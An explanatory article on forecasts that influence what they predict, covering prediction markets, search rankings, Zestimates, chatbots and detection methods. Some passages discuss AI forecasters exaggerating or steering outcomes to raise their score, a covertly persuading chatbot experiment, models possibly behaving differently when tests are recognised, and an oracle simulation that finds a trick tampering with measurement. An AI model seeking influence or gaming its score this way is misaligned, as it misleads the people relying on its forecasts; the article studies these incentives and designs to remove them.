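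It costs more to move prices in the prediction markets that journalists quote. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) linked 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to news articles. Where trading had a detectable effect on price, a five-point change typically went with about $21,800 of net buying or selling. The figure was about $5,200 in the least prominent fifth of markets and $56,900 in the most prominent fifth.

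News articles quoted a market's odds about a third more often than usual in the three days after a sudden price move, perhaps because the same events attracted both traders and reporters. The least prominent markets were cheap to move, but only 0.55% of their moves led to a citation within a week, compared with 6.93% in the most prominent markets.

No published study has measured whether market odds affected turnout or vote choice in the 2026 midterms. Ibrahim and Zaki counted quotations in the news and did not study readers. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which simulates traders, leaves any effect of prices on voting to later research.

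The evidence is clearer that market odds affected how some people judged a result. When Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, right-wing influencers cited the odds, which had favoured him to advance, as evidence of fraud.

### Traders who want to move votes

Most of a prediction market's influence on voters is incidental. A trader who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning will buy at 50 cents whether or not any voter sees the price. The influence is sought only if the trader buys because voters might react.

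Observers can't tell from the price alone which kind of trader is buying. In 2024, Trump's chances were higher on Polymarket than in most forecasts, and the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation was the likely reason. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Kalshi has since suspended several candidates for betting on their own races. A candidate might do this to look stronger, or because they know something that other traders don't.

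A manipulator's expected loss can be much smaller than the amount traded. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of winning and a supporter buys a million contracts at an average price of 45 cents. The supporter pays $450,000 and can expect $400,000 back, an average loss of $50,000. If the higher odds attract enough votes to raise the candidate's chance to 46%, the expected return rises to $460,000, and the supporter can expect a profit of $10,000. Someone with no interest in politics could then try to sway voters for profit, much like the share analyst who exaggerated a price target.

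Other traders can spoil this plan by selling at the inflated price. *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* describes how traders quickly corrected Mitt Romney's odds on the market Intrade after an attempt to move them in 2012. But a brief surge might be enough if it is well timed. Good Authority's *the perils of election prediction markets* describes a scenario by Andy Hall in which JD Vance's price jumps in October 2028, during a tied presidential race, and CNN covers the jump in great detail.

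The manipulator would still have to guess how voters will react. Higher odds help a candidate if there is a bandwagon effect or if the opponent's supporters give up, but they hurt if the candidate's own supporters decide they don't need to vote. A manipulator who supports the candidate but is unsure which reaction is stronger can't tell whether to buy or sell the candidate's contracts.

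## How large incidental effects are when one forecaster reaches many people

A forecaster who only wants to be accurate may never think about how people will react, yet may reach far more people than a trader who tries to sway voters. The effect on events depends on how many people see the forecast, how much each person responds, and whether other forecasters make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured some of these quantities for search engines and house prices, but for general-purpose chatbots most are still guesses.

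### Performative power

Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a forecast's influence depends on whether its publisher has a monopoly or faces competitors. Hardt and colleagues turned this idea into something measurable. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change it can cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people, and z(u) is the current data on person u, such as weekly hours spent watching news videos. F is the set of changes the firm could make, and z_f(u) is what that person's data would be after change f. The function dist measures the gap between z(u) and z_f(u), E averages over chance, and the sum divided by |U| averages over people. "Sup" (supremum) takes the largest average effect across the changes in F.

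Suppose a video platform is considering two changes. The first would make half its viewers watch 30 more minutes of news a week and not affect the rest, an average change of 15 minutes. The second would make half of them watch 20 minutes more and the other half 20 minutes less. Total viewing would stay the same, but each person's viewing would change by 20 minutes, so the platform's power is at least 20 minutes. It could be higher, because another change might have a larger effect, so an experiment that tries a few changes gives only a lower limit on a firm's power.

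The firm's motives don't enter the formula, so P limits sought and incidental influence alike.

### What a firm can gain by steering

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering people. If θ_SL is the model that best fits data from any past deployment, and θ_PO is the performative optimum, then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is again the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data.

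The proof starts from the fact that each of the firm's models produces data within P of the present data. The data from two models are therefore at most 2P apart, and moving a model from one of these sets of data to the other changes its loss by at most 2LP. So the optimal model's loss is at most 2LP higher on the past data than on the data it would produce itself. The fitted model does at least as well as the optimal one on the past data, and deploying it raises its loss by at most another 2LP, so its loss after deployment is at most 4LP above the optimal model's.

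This limit can be very loose, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. The film forecaster from earlier publishes 70% and could lower the film's chance of a profit by at most 14 points, by publishing 0% instead. Under the quadratic score, L is 1, so the theorem limits the gain from steering to 0.56, but the actual gain was 0.0027.

The limit on the gain becomes useful when power is very small. If the forecaster reached only a hundredth of the audience, the influence slope would fall from 0.2 to 0.002 and the limit would fall to 0.0056. The forecast's influence on the film would fall a hundredfold, but the actual gain would fall much further, to about 0.00000016, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the slope when the slope is small. As a forecaster's reach shrinks, the reward for seeking influence therefore becomes negligible well before the incidental influence does.

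Competition has a similar effect. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which people divide themselves evenly among many firms, each trying to minimise its performative risk. As the number of firms grows, their models approach a performatively stable one. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly and choose the performative optimum. For the coin whose chance of heads was 0.64 + 0.2p, with p now the average of the published forecasts, the results are:

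| Competing forecasters | Forecast each publishes | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| 10 | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Very many | 80% | 80% |

When there are very many forecasters, competition stops them from exaggerating to steer the outcome. But the chance of heads is still six points higher than if they all published 50%, and no single forecaster could undo this incidental effect.

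### Measuring the power of a search engine

The main measurement of performative power comes from online search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Part of the case depended on how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results.

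Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested this without Google's cooperation. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which rearranged the results each time a participant searched on Google or Bing. It picked a layout at random, kept that layout if the search was repeated, and recorded the position of the result the participant clicked. The extension rearranged the results before the page appeared, which took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. It never stored what people searched for.

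Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks on pages that the extension couldn't read reliably and clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while they were still aware of the experiment. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Effect |
|---|---|
| Swap first and second results | First result's share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% |
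| Swap first and third results | First result's share falls by 27 points |
| Swap second and third results | Second result loses 39% of its clicks |
| Add a shopping box | First result loses 23% of its clicks |
| Add a shopping box and adverts | First result loses 44% |
| Add a shopping box and swap first and second results | First result loses 53% |
| Add a shopping box and adverts, and swap first and second results | First result loses 66% |

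The last four rows cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. Powermeter never added anything to a page, so the researchers calculated these effects by hiding boxes and adverts that were already there. The effect of a swap seemed even larger on Bing, but they had data from only about 600 Bing searches.

The first result got the most clicks on average, even when Powermeter had put it there at random. If a search engine judged its ranking by clicks alone, almost any order would therefore seem correct. Google's order was still informative, because its usual first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

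Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also use such figures to estimate the effect on a whole business. Suppose Google supplies 80% of the visits a price-comparison site receives through links, and the site is among the top two results for 70% of those Google visits. If a rearrangement reduces clicks by 66% for the first result and somewhat less for the second, the average loss is about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visits through links. The 66% is a measurement, and the 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision. The 70% and the smaller effect on the second result are assumptions.

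### From search results to forecasts

Search rankings are based on predictions about which page each person will find useful, so some of this evidence applies to forecasting. The experiment shows how a very small prediction error can have a large effect. If a search engine rates one page at 0.501 and another at 0.500, an error of 0.002 can swap them, and the first page can then lose almost half its clicks. Other systems that turn scores into ranks or categories could have the same problem, such as a hospital system that offers follow-up care to the hundred patients with the highest predicted risk.

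The method carries over too. An outside researcher could randomly vary the forecasts that volunteers see and record what they do next.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to bigger decisions, such as withdrawing savings or switching votes. Clicking on the second search result instead of the first takes no extra effort, and the two pages may be almost equally good. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found larger effects for searches with more candidate results, perhaps because those results differed less in relevance. Ordinary polls had little effect on turnout in the field experiments described earlier. The researchers had also contacted the volunteers personally, so even the figures for search may not hold for all users.

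### House prices

House prices are a closer comparison because the prediction is a number and the outcome involves a lot of money. The American property website Zillow publishes an estimated value, called a Zestimate, for 104 million homes. Buyers and sellers can see it, and Zillow uses the resulting sale prices to calculate later estimates.

A high Zestimate and a high sale price often go together because the house is a good one. To isolate the Zestimate's effect on the price, two groups of researchers used the days when Zillow updated its algorithm and Zestimates jumped although the houses hadn't changed. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) studied homes in three zip codes around Pittsburgh and found that raising a Zestimate by $10,000 raised the expected sale price by $1,500, an influence slope of 0.15.

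Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used 2019 updates in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. A 1% higher Zestimate led sellers to ask for 0.733% more. The same increase also raised the sale price by 0.081% among homes with the same asking price. These figures are hard to reconcile with a slope of 0.15, since homes usually sell for close to their asking price. The slope for sale prices could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to about 0.75.

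Because Zestimates influence sale prices, they look more accurate than they are. Suppose a house would have sold for $300,000 without a Zestimate, and Zillow values it at $330,000. With a slope of 0.15, the house sells for $304,500, so the recorded error is $25,500 instead of $30,000.

Errors can also spread to other houses, because Zillow bases each estimate largely on recent sales of similar homes nearby. Malik and Manzoor found that when the average price of those sales rose by 1%, the Zestimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%. By their figures, if every Zestimate in a town were 10% too high, sale prices would rise by 1.5%, and the next round of Zestimates would be 1.0% to 1.2% too high. After another round, the error would be just over 0.1%.

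Fu and colleagues also found in simulations that errors fade, and they checked this against home prices from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Just after the United States declared a national emergency in March 2020, prices were unusually high in some zip codes and unusually low in others. The gap between the two groups disappeared within a few months, whereas it should have lasted or grown if the Zestimate preserved these chance differences.

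This is good evidence about one-off errors, but a persistent bias behaves differently. Suppose Zillow's algorithm adds 1% to every estimate in every round and otherwise follows sale prices exactly. With a slope of 0.15, sale prices settle 0.18% above their proper level. With a slope of 0.733, they settle 2.7% above it, which is more than the 1% the algorithm adds each round. Fu and colleagues' simulation assumes that errors in opposite directions eventually cancel out. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) objects that strategic behaviour by buyers and sellers could make both kinds of error push prices the same way.

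The slope may also change. In Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model, sale prices move towards Zestimates, which makes the estimates look more accurate. Zillow then displays a narrower range around each estimate, people rely on the estimates more, and sale prices move closer still. If nothing stops this process, people eventually follow the Zestimate completely and prices no longer depend on what buyers would otherwise have paid. The model assumes that people trust the displayed range. Malik and Manzoor found that reliance on the Zestimate varied with the width of that range, but they say their data don't confirm the rest of the process.

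Zillow's displayed ranges may have been overconfident, or too narrow, before it overhauled its algorithm in June 2021. When it did, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, yet the displayed range grew from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value.

Incidental influence can still have large benefits. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) describes a study by Runshan Fu and four other researchers. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, they found that the Zestimate increased buyers' surplus by 5.94% and sellers' profits by 4.36% on average, because sellers who are less uncertain about a home's value can hold out for a better offer. Estimates that were too low sometimes reduced sale prices, but the benefit of less uncertainty outweighed these losses.

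### Schools and hospitals

The effects of forecasts in schools and hospitals are harder to measure because they depend on what the staff do. Wisconsin's education department ran a system from 2012 to 2023 that estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. If it worked as intended, its warnings should have helped flagged students graduate on time, making the warnings false. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and collected no systematic data on what they did. Without such records, researchers can't easily tell whether a flagged student graduated because of the warning or would have graduated anyway.

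The medical forecasts of death and readmission that Fybish and Susnjak describe show a way that large effects could arise, but they don't provide an influence slope to use in an estimate.

### Shared and independent errors

A forecaster's errors matter more to the public as a whole when everybody receives the same ones. Suppose ten forecasters each reach a tenth of the public. Each one's error is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the errors are independent. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so the average forecast that the public receives has a typical error of only

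5/√10 ≈ 1.6 points.

If a single forecaster with the same accuracy reaches everyone, nothing cancels and the typical error is the full 5 points.

Real forecasters are unlikely to be completely independent, because they use much of the same data. If ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the typical error of the average becomes 5√((1 + 9ρ)/10).

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average forecast |
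|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 points |
| 0.2 | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 3.7 points |
| 0.9 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 5 points |

Most of the protection is gone once the correlation reaches 0.5. Ten companies reselling forecasts from the same model would offer almost none.

Each person still receives a forecast with a typical error of 5 points, however many forecasters there are. For outcomes that concern one person at a time, such as a patient's treatment, ten independent models may do about as much harm in total as one shared model. The number of forecasters matters for outcomes that depend on what many people do together, such as a bank run, an election or a traffic jam.

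Sharing one forecaster matters most when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose a bank fails if the average forecast overstates the danger by more than 4 points, and forecast errors are normally distributed. A single shared forecaster makes an error that large about 21% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for the average of ten independent forecasters. The typical error is only about three times larger with the shared forecaster, but the bank fails about 37 times as often.

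Errors can also cancel over time. If a forecaster's random errors are typically 5 points and independent from one event to the next, their average over 100 events is typically only 0.5 points. Averaging doesn't reduce a steady bias of 1 point. If the forecaster reaches many people about many events, a small bias can therefore shift long-run averages more than large random errors.

### An estimate for widely used chatbots

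A few chatbots now have enough users to act as shared forecasters. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one in seven people in the world. PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Adding the two figures would overstate the total because many people use both. Both figures also include people who use a chatbot for any purpose, and most of them may never ask for a forecast.

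A rough estimate of a chatbot's effect on a collective outcome is

typical effect = share of people who see the forecast × influence slope × typical error.

Suppose 40% of adults in a country use the same chatbot and a quarter of those ask it about a particular event, so 10% of adults see its forecast. With a slope of 0.15 and a typical error of 5 points, the effect is 0.1 × 0.15 × 5 = 0.075 points. The table compares this with cases where everyone sees a forecast and a case where ten independent chatbots split the same audience equally.

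| People who see a forecast | Influence slope | Effect with one shared chatbot | Effect with ten independent chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.075 points | 0.024 points |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.75 points | 0.24 points |
| 100% | 0.733 | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |

Only the two slopes are measurements, and both come from American house prices, the second from asking prices. The audience, the size and independence of the errors, and the idea that effects add up across people are all assumptions, so every effect in the table is an extrapolation. The effects differ by a factor of about 150, which makes the calculation more useful for showing which quantities researchers need to measure than for predicting what a chatbot will do. It also leaves out thresholds, which could turn a small average effect into a large one.

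### Whether small nudges add up

The estimate above covers a single forecast. People who talk to a chatbot every day might receive hundreds of small nudges in a year, and if their effects accumulated, the total could be much larger. The best evidence on this is about arguments rather than forecasts, and it suggests that such effects may accumulate very little.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes/no question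 about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

A chatbot that tries to change people's minds should have at least as much effect as one that influences them by accident, so the small effect in this experiment is a reason to doubt large estimates of incidental influence. But the effect may have been small because the policy rarely came up and people received few nudges. A one-point shift would also matter in a close election if it went entirely to one side. In this experiment, supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, like the viewers who watched 20 minutes more or less news.

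Chatbots can persuade people who engage with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that chatbots changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that no comparable effect has appeared outside such studies. Both claims are compatible with the covert experiment, since people seldom talk to a chatbot in order to have their minds changed.

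A forecast also has to change what people do, and beliefs often affect actions only weakly. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) suggest in *What Would Jeeves Do?* that people may know what is likely to happen without knowing how to respond. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans. Some received information about past inflation, some talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, some did both and the rest did neither. Talking to the assistant barely changed how uncertain people were about inflation, but it changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending.

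A chatbot that adds advice to its forecast may therefore have a different influence slope from a newspaper that prints the same number. In this experiment, the assistant generally told people to spend less. If millions of households received that advice at once, their reactions wouldn't cancel out as independent errors do. Lower spending could slow the economy, which would make a forecast of hard times look more accurate than it was.

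## Telling sought from incidental influence in a working system

Suppose a newspaper publishes a 90% chance of a run for each of 100 similar banks, and 90 of them suffer one. The banks may have been so weak that 90 runs would have happened anyway, and the newspaper foresaw this. Or depositors may have reacted to the forecasts, in which case the newspaper may have reached 90% by correcting earlier errors, as the *Courier* did, or picked it because near-certain runs are easy to predict, as the *Herald* did. The forecasts and outcomes look the same in all three cases, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. An investigator has to change something or find out how the newspaper arrived at its forecasts.

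### Withholding or randomising forecasts

The most direct way to measure influence is to vary what readers see and compare the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases this takes. The investigator gives each case one of two forecasts at random and checks whether the event is more common in one group. If its probability is α₀ in one group and α₁ in the other, each group needs about

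N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases, where 3.84 is the usual 5% threshold for a chi-squared test. In the earlier film example, random forecasts of 60% and 80% would lead to a profit 68% and 72% of the time, so each group needs about 1,000 films. Even then the test would miss the effect about half the time, because N is the size at which a typical result only just reaches significance. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many films.

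Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. With 10,000 cases per group and probabilities near 50%, any difference below about 1.4 percentage points falls into such a region. A negative result therefore sets only an upper bound on the influence.

The random assignment is essential because a good forecaster gives high forecasts to weak banks. Without it, banks with high forecasts would have more runs than banks with low forecasts even if nobody read the newspaper.

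Few editors would print a random 90% chance of a bank run. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, suggest a gentler method, which is to add a little random noise to each prediction and see whether later results follow the noise. Nothing else is related to the noise, so any such link must run through publication. The estimated slope is

Cov(later result, noise) / Var(noise).

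When the noise is small, measuring its effect takes many forecasts. If the noise moves each forecast up or down by 5 points and the event has a 70% chance, measuring a slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 8,400 forecasts. Wager and colleagues tried the method on a search engine's classifier, using the model's next prediction as the later result. The method recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well, but they had added the feedback to old log files themselves.

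*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) adapts the idea to continuous streams of data. Its method forces a prediction on each group of cases and keeps switching which group gets which prediction. The feedback is self-fulfilling if a kind of case becomes more common where the method predicts it, and self-defeating if it becomes rarer.

All these experiments can miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions, because the group averages may not change. They can also give wrong results if a run on one bank frightens depositors at another. They don't work for a single national election, which can't be divided into groups.

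Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study this kind of influence, so they used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's, and the effect was so small that the method detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. This shows that the method can work on real data, but not how much forecasts influence outcomes, because a position on a page isn't a forecast.

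Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only how readers respond, which is the same for the *Courier* and the *Herald*. It can rule out both kinds of influence if it finds no response, but it can't show which newspaper sought to influence its readers.

### Sealing some of the forecasts

The newspaper could instead write a forecast for every bank and let someone else draw lots to decide which to print and which to keep sealed. If the forecasts that give a 90% chance of a run are as accurate sealed as printed, the newspaper had good foresight. If runs follow 90% of the printed ones but only 10% of the sealed ones, its good record depends on its influence.

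That still doesn't show that the newspaper sought the influence. A forecaster who honestly allows for readers' reactions aims to be accurate once the forecast is published, and the same forecast may be badly wrong if nobody sees it. The wheat economist's 50% forecast is exactly right when published, but would be 30 points too low if kept secret.

The lottery also matters because an editor choosing which forecasts to print would probably pick the most alarming cases. Leaks are another problem, because a sealed forecast that reaches depositors can be self-fulfilling, just like a printed one.

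Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar arrangement in medicine, in which a hold-out group of patients receives standard care whatever the model predicts. The model doesn't influence these patients' outcomes, so the hospital can also use the outcomes to retrain it. Such groups are difficult to set up, and a hospital may be unwilling to ignore a warning that could save a patient.

### Overconfidence that grows with influence

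A forecaster that maximises its expected quadratic score exaggerates in proportion to the influence slope, as follows from the balance condition. When it publishes 80%, the error is 0.3 times the slope, so it is zero without influence and 9 percentage points at a slope of 0.3. There is no reason to expect ordinary overconfidence to follow this pattern, and it also occurs in forecasters with no influence.

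The table shows invented records for three forecasters. Each row covers 1,000 forecasts of 80% by each forecaster, and the numbers show how many of the predicted events happened.

| Influence slope | Score maximiser | Ordinary overconfident forecaster | Accurate forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 803 | 742 | 797 |
| 0.1 | 768 | 737 | 806 |
| 0.2 | 742 | 745 | 795 |
| 0.3 | 709 | 736 | 803 |

The 0.2 row alone doesn't distinguish the score maximiser from the ordinary overconfident forecaster. Across all four rows, the score maximiser becomes less accurate as its influence grows, while the overconfident forecaster's error hardly changes. Detecting this pattern takes a lot of data, because with 100 forecasts per row instead of 1,000, the expected difference in accuracy between the top and bottom rows would be only about one and a half times its standard error.

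The investigator also needs to know the influence slopes, probably from a randomised experiment, and the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the error at a slope of 0.3 would be 6.7 points instead of 9. When the slope is negative, a score maximiser understates probabilities above 50%, so pooling events with positive and negative slopes could hide the pattern.

The test can also produce a false alarm. Widely read forecasts may concern harder events, such as national elections, and an ordinary forecaster may be more overconfident about those. Randomly varying how many people see each forecast would deal with this.

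It can also miss forecasters that do seek influence, since the *Herald* sought it with a perfectly accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when several forecasts are accurate, the best-scoring one never lies between two others. But ordinary retraining also moves away from the middle forecast, the bank's 60%, so a forecaster that always avoids the middle one is not necessarily seeking influence.

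If the investigator can rerun the process, starting from different forecasts helps. Retraining ends at 10% or 90%, depending on the starting forecast. A program that searches every possible forecast for the best expected score publishes 100% wherever it starts. A program that improves its expected score in small steps may also depend on the starting forecast, but it stops at about 3% or 100%, and neither is accurate.

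### Training and selection records

An investigator can use records to check whether influence could have been rewarded. The investigator looks for every outcome that followed publication and checks whether anyone used it to train or choose a forecaster. If nobody did, training on outcomes cannot have rewarded influence. If somebody did, the investigator then checks whether the rival forecasts or models were scored against the same outcomes, as they are in ordinary retraining.

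After an A/B test, the investigator can rescore all the versions on the same people's behaviour, as described earlier, but only if the company kept the losing versions, the forecasts and the publication dates.

The records have to cover every stage of selection, because in Krueger and colleagues' experiments an outer layer of selection was enough to reveal an incentive that the inner training had hidden. Informal choices are the easiest to miss. An editor who drops a forecaster after a bad month may not record why, and a company that buys a model may know little about how its makers chose it. Even if the records are complete and reassuring, a general-purpose model may have learned to pursue high scores on other tasks and may do the same when it forecasts.

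### Changing what the forecaster believes

An investigator could ask a forecaster about the same event twice, saying once that the forecast will stay sealed and once that it will be on the front page. This works only with forecasters that can take publication into account, such as people or language models. A simple statistical model gives the same answer both times, even if its makers chose it for its influence. If a language model's answer doesn't change, this suggests that its forecasts don't depend on whether people will read them, but the model may also not have treated the statements about publication as true.

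A changed answer may not show whether the forecaster was aiming for accuracy or a high score. The wheat economist would say 80% in private and 50% in public with either aim. In the film example, the two aims lead to different public forecasts, but the investigator could recognise the score maximiser's forecast as an exaggeration only by knowing how the audience responds. The test would then be another way of looking for overconfidence.

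When a system has several fixed points, an investigator can separate the two motives without measuring any error. For the bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would be equally accurate, so the investigator can change the scoring rule, which matters only to a forecaster choosing by score. A score maximiser would publish something close to 90% under the exponential scoring rule described earlier, and something close to 10% under its mirror image. A forecaster that cares only about accuracy has no reason to switch when the rule changes. If the forecaster switches when it expects to be read, but gives the same answer under both rules when it expects the forecast to stay sealed, it is choosing by score.

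Højmark and colleagues did something similar in coding rather than forecasting, giving copies of o3 opposite accounts of what its grader rewarded. The approach could fail if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

### When experiments are impossible

Investigators often have only past records, which may not show whether forecasts affected outcomes. Suppose each bank has a weakness score x between 0 and 1, and the chance of a run is 0.3x + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. If a newspaper always publishes the accurate forecast, then p = 0.6x, and the chance of a run is also 0.6x. But the records would look the same if the chance of a run were 0.6x whatever anybody published. Because the forecast depends entirely on x, equally weak banks always get the same forecast, so investigators can't compare the effects of different forecasts on them, however many banks the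 records cover.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If a forecast is fully determined by its inputs, records alone can't identify its effect without further assumptions. The paper describes three situations in which records are enough, provided the forecasts were saved.

Sometimes the forecasts already contain some randomness, for instance because a company added noise to protect privacy. The records then show the effects of forecasts only within the range of that noise.

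Another is that the forecasting model is more complicated than the process it describes. If the newspaper publishes p = 0.4x + 0.2x² instead, the chance of a run becomes 0.5x + 0.1x². An investigator who knows that weakness itself has a linear effect can attribute the whole x² term to the forecast, and dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives the correct slope of 0.5. If the effect of weakness is actually curved, this calculation gives the wrong answer, and the investigator could not detect the mistake from the records.

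Last, the forecasts come in categories. Banks just above and just below the line between "safe" and "at risk" are nearly identical but receive different labels, so a sudden jump in runs at the line is probably due to the label. Without stronger assumptions, this comparison gives the label's effect only for banks near the line.

*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows that records over time can help investigators estimate a forecast's effect even when the forecasts contain no randomness. Suppose a newspaper bases each day's forecast of a bank's withdrawals on that day's withdrawals and its previous forecast. An unexpected event on Monday changes the forecasts for some banks, and the change carries over into Tuesday's forecasts. A second event on Tuesday shifts withdrawals again, so some banks with different histories end up with equal withdrawals but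 different forecasts. Investigators can then compare what happens to those banks on Wednesday. In the paper's model, two such shocks are enough if the forecaster responds to them and only the previous day matters.

That last assumption matters because matching cases on a longer history soon leaves many without a comparison. Cheng and colleagues illustrated this with American avocado sales, dividing prices and demand into high and low. Every history had examples of both prices when they matched on demand in one earlier period, but 73 of the 145 histories had no example of a high price when they matched on nine periods.

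In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) applied the category method to Wisconsin's dropout warning system, which turned each student's score into a low, moderate or high risk category. Using records of more than 200,000 students, they compared students on either side of the dividing lines. They estimate that being placed in a higher risk category raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, which would make the warnings partly self-defeating, as the state intended. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so there may have been no benefit, and the result was no clearer among schools that actively used the system.

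This study, the Zestimate research and the Powermeter experiment measured how real systems influenced people. None tested whether that influence affected which predictions or models the operators chose.

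## Ways to remove the incentive or the influence

It is hard to tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster sought its influence, so several researchers have looked for designs that would give it no reason to. Such designs may leave the influence in place. An editor who graded the *Herald* on error alone would remove its reason to seek influence, but the paper could still publish a 90% chance of a run, and depositors would start as many runs as before. Removing the influence requires keeping the forecast from people who might act on it, or publishing it in a form that doesn't change what they do.

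### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

AI safety researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an "oracle". Armstrong, who invented the perverse donor, also proposed a *counterfactual oracle*. It makes a forecast, and a random draw then determines whether anyone sees it. The forecast is scored only if the draw hides it. A hidden forecast can't affect the event, so steering can't improve the oracle's score, and the oracle always scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

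*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) showed that the idea also works for a program that has no score to maximise and only predicts the next entry in a sequence. Each hidden forecast leaves a marker in the sequence, and the program always predicts as if the marker had just appeared. Both versions fail if hidden forecasts leak, because they require that the content of a hidden forecast not change the chance of any outcome.

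Armstrong also compared the design with three others in a simulation. Each forecaster predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the published prediction changes the average outcome. Two predictions, −2 and 4, are right on average, but outcomes vary much more after a prediction of 4, so the squared error is far larger there. Armstrong added a narrow range of predictions near 2.5 that always come exactly true, to represent an answer that tricks its readers or tampers with the measurement.

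| Forecaster | Prediction it settled on | Average squared error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all past outcomes, ignoring its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tries 101 values and keeps the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Learns only from hidden predictions | 1 | 2 |

The first forecaster was in effect retraining, and its errors were larger once it had settled than while it was still learning. With only 11 options, the second never found the trick. The third found it and kept using it. The trick couldn't help the counterfactual oracle, because it only works when someone sees the prediction. The system published a zero in place of each hidden prediction, and the outcome then averaged 1, so the oracle learned to predict 1. But publishing a prediction of 1 raises the average outcome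 to 2, so the oracle's predictions were wrong whenever people read them.

This drawback can be large, as the wheat economist's case shows. The chance of a glut is 80% if nobody reads a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers that chance by 0.6 points.

| What the economist aims for | Forecast | Chance of a glut after publication | Change caused by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
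| The best expected score after publication | 50% | 50% | −30 points |
| Accuracy after publication | 50% | 50% | −30 points |
| Accuracy if nobody reads the forecast | 80% | 32% | −48 points |

The growers' reaction doesn't affect the counterfactual forecaster's score, but its forecast changes the harvest more than the score-maximising forecaster's does. Its forecast of 80% is also 48 percentage points too high. An editor could add that the 80% holds only if growers ignore the forecast, but each grower would then have to guess how many others will ignore it.

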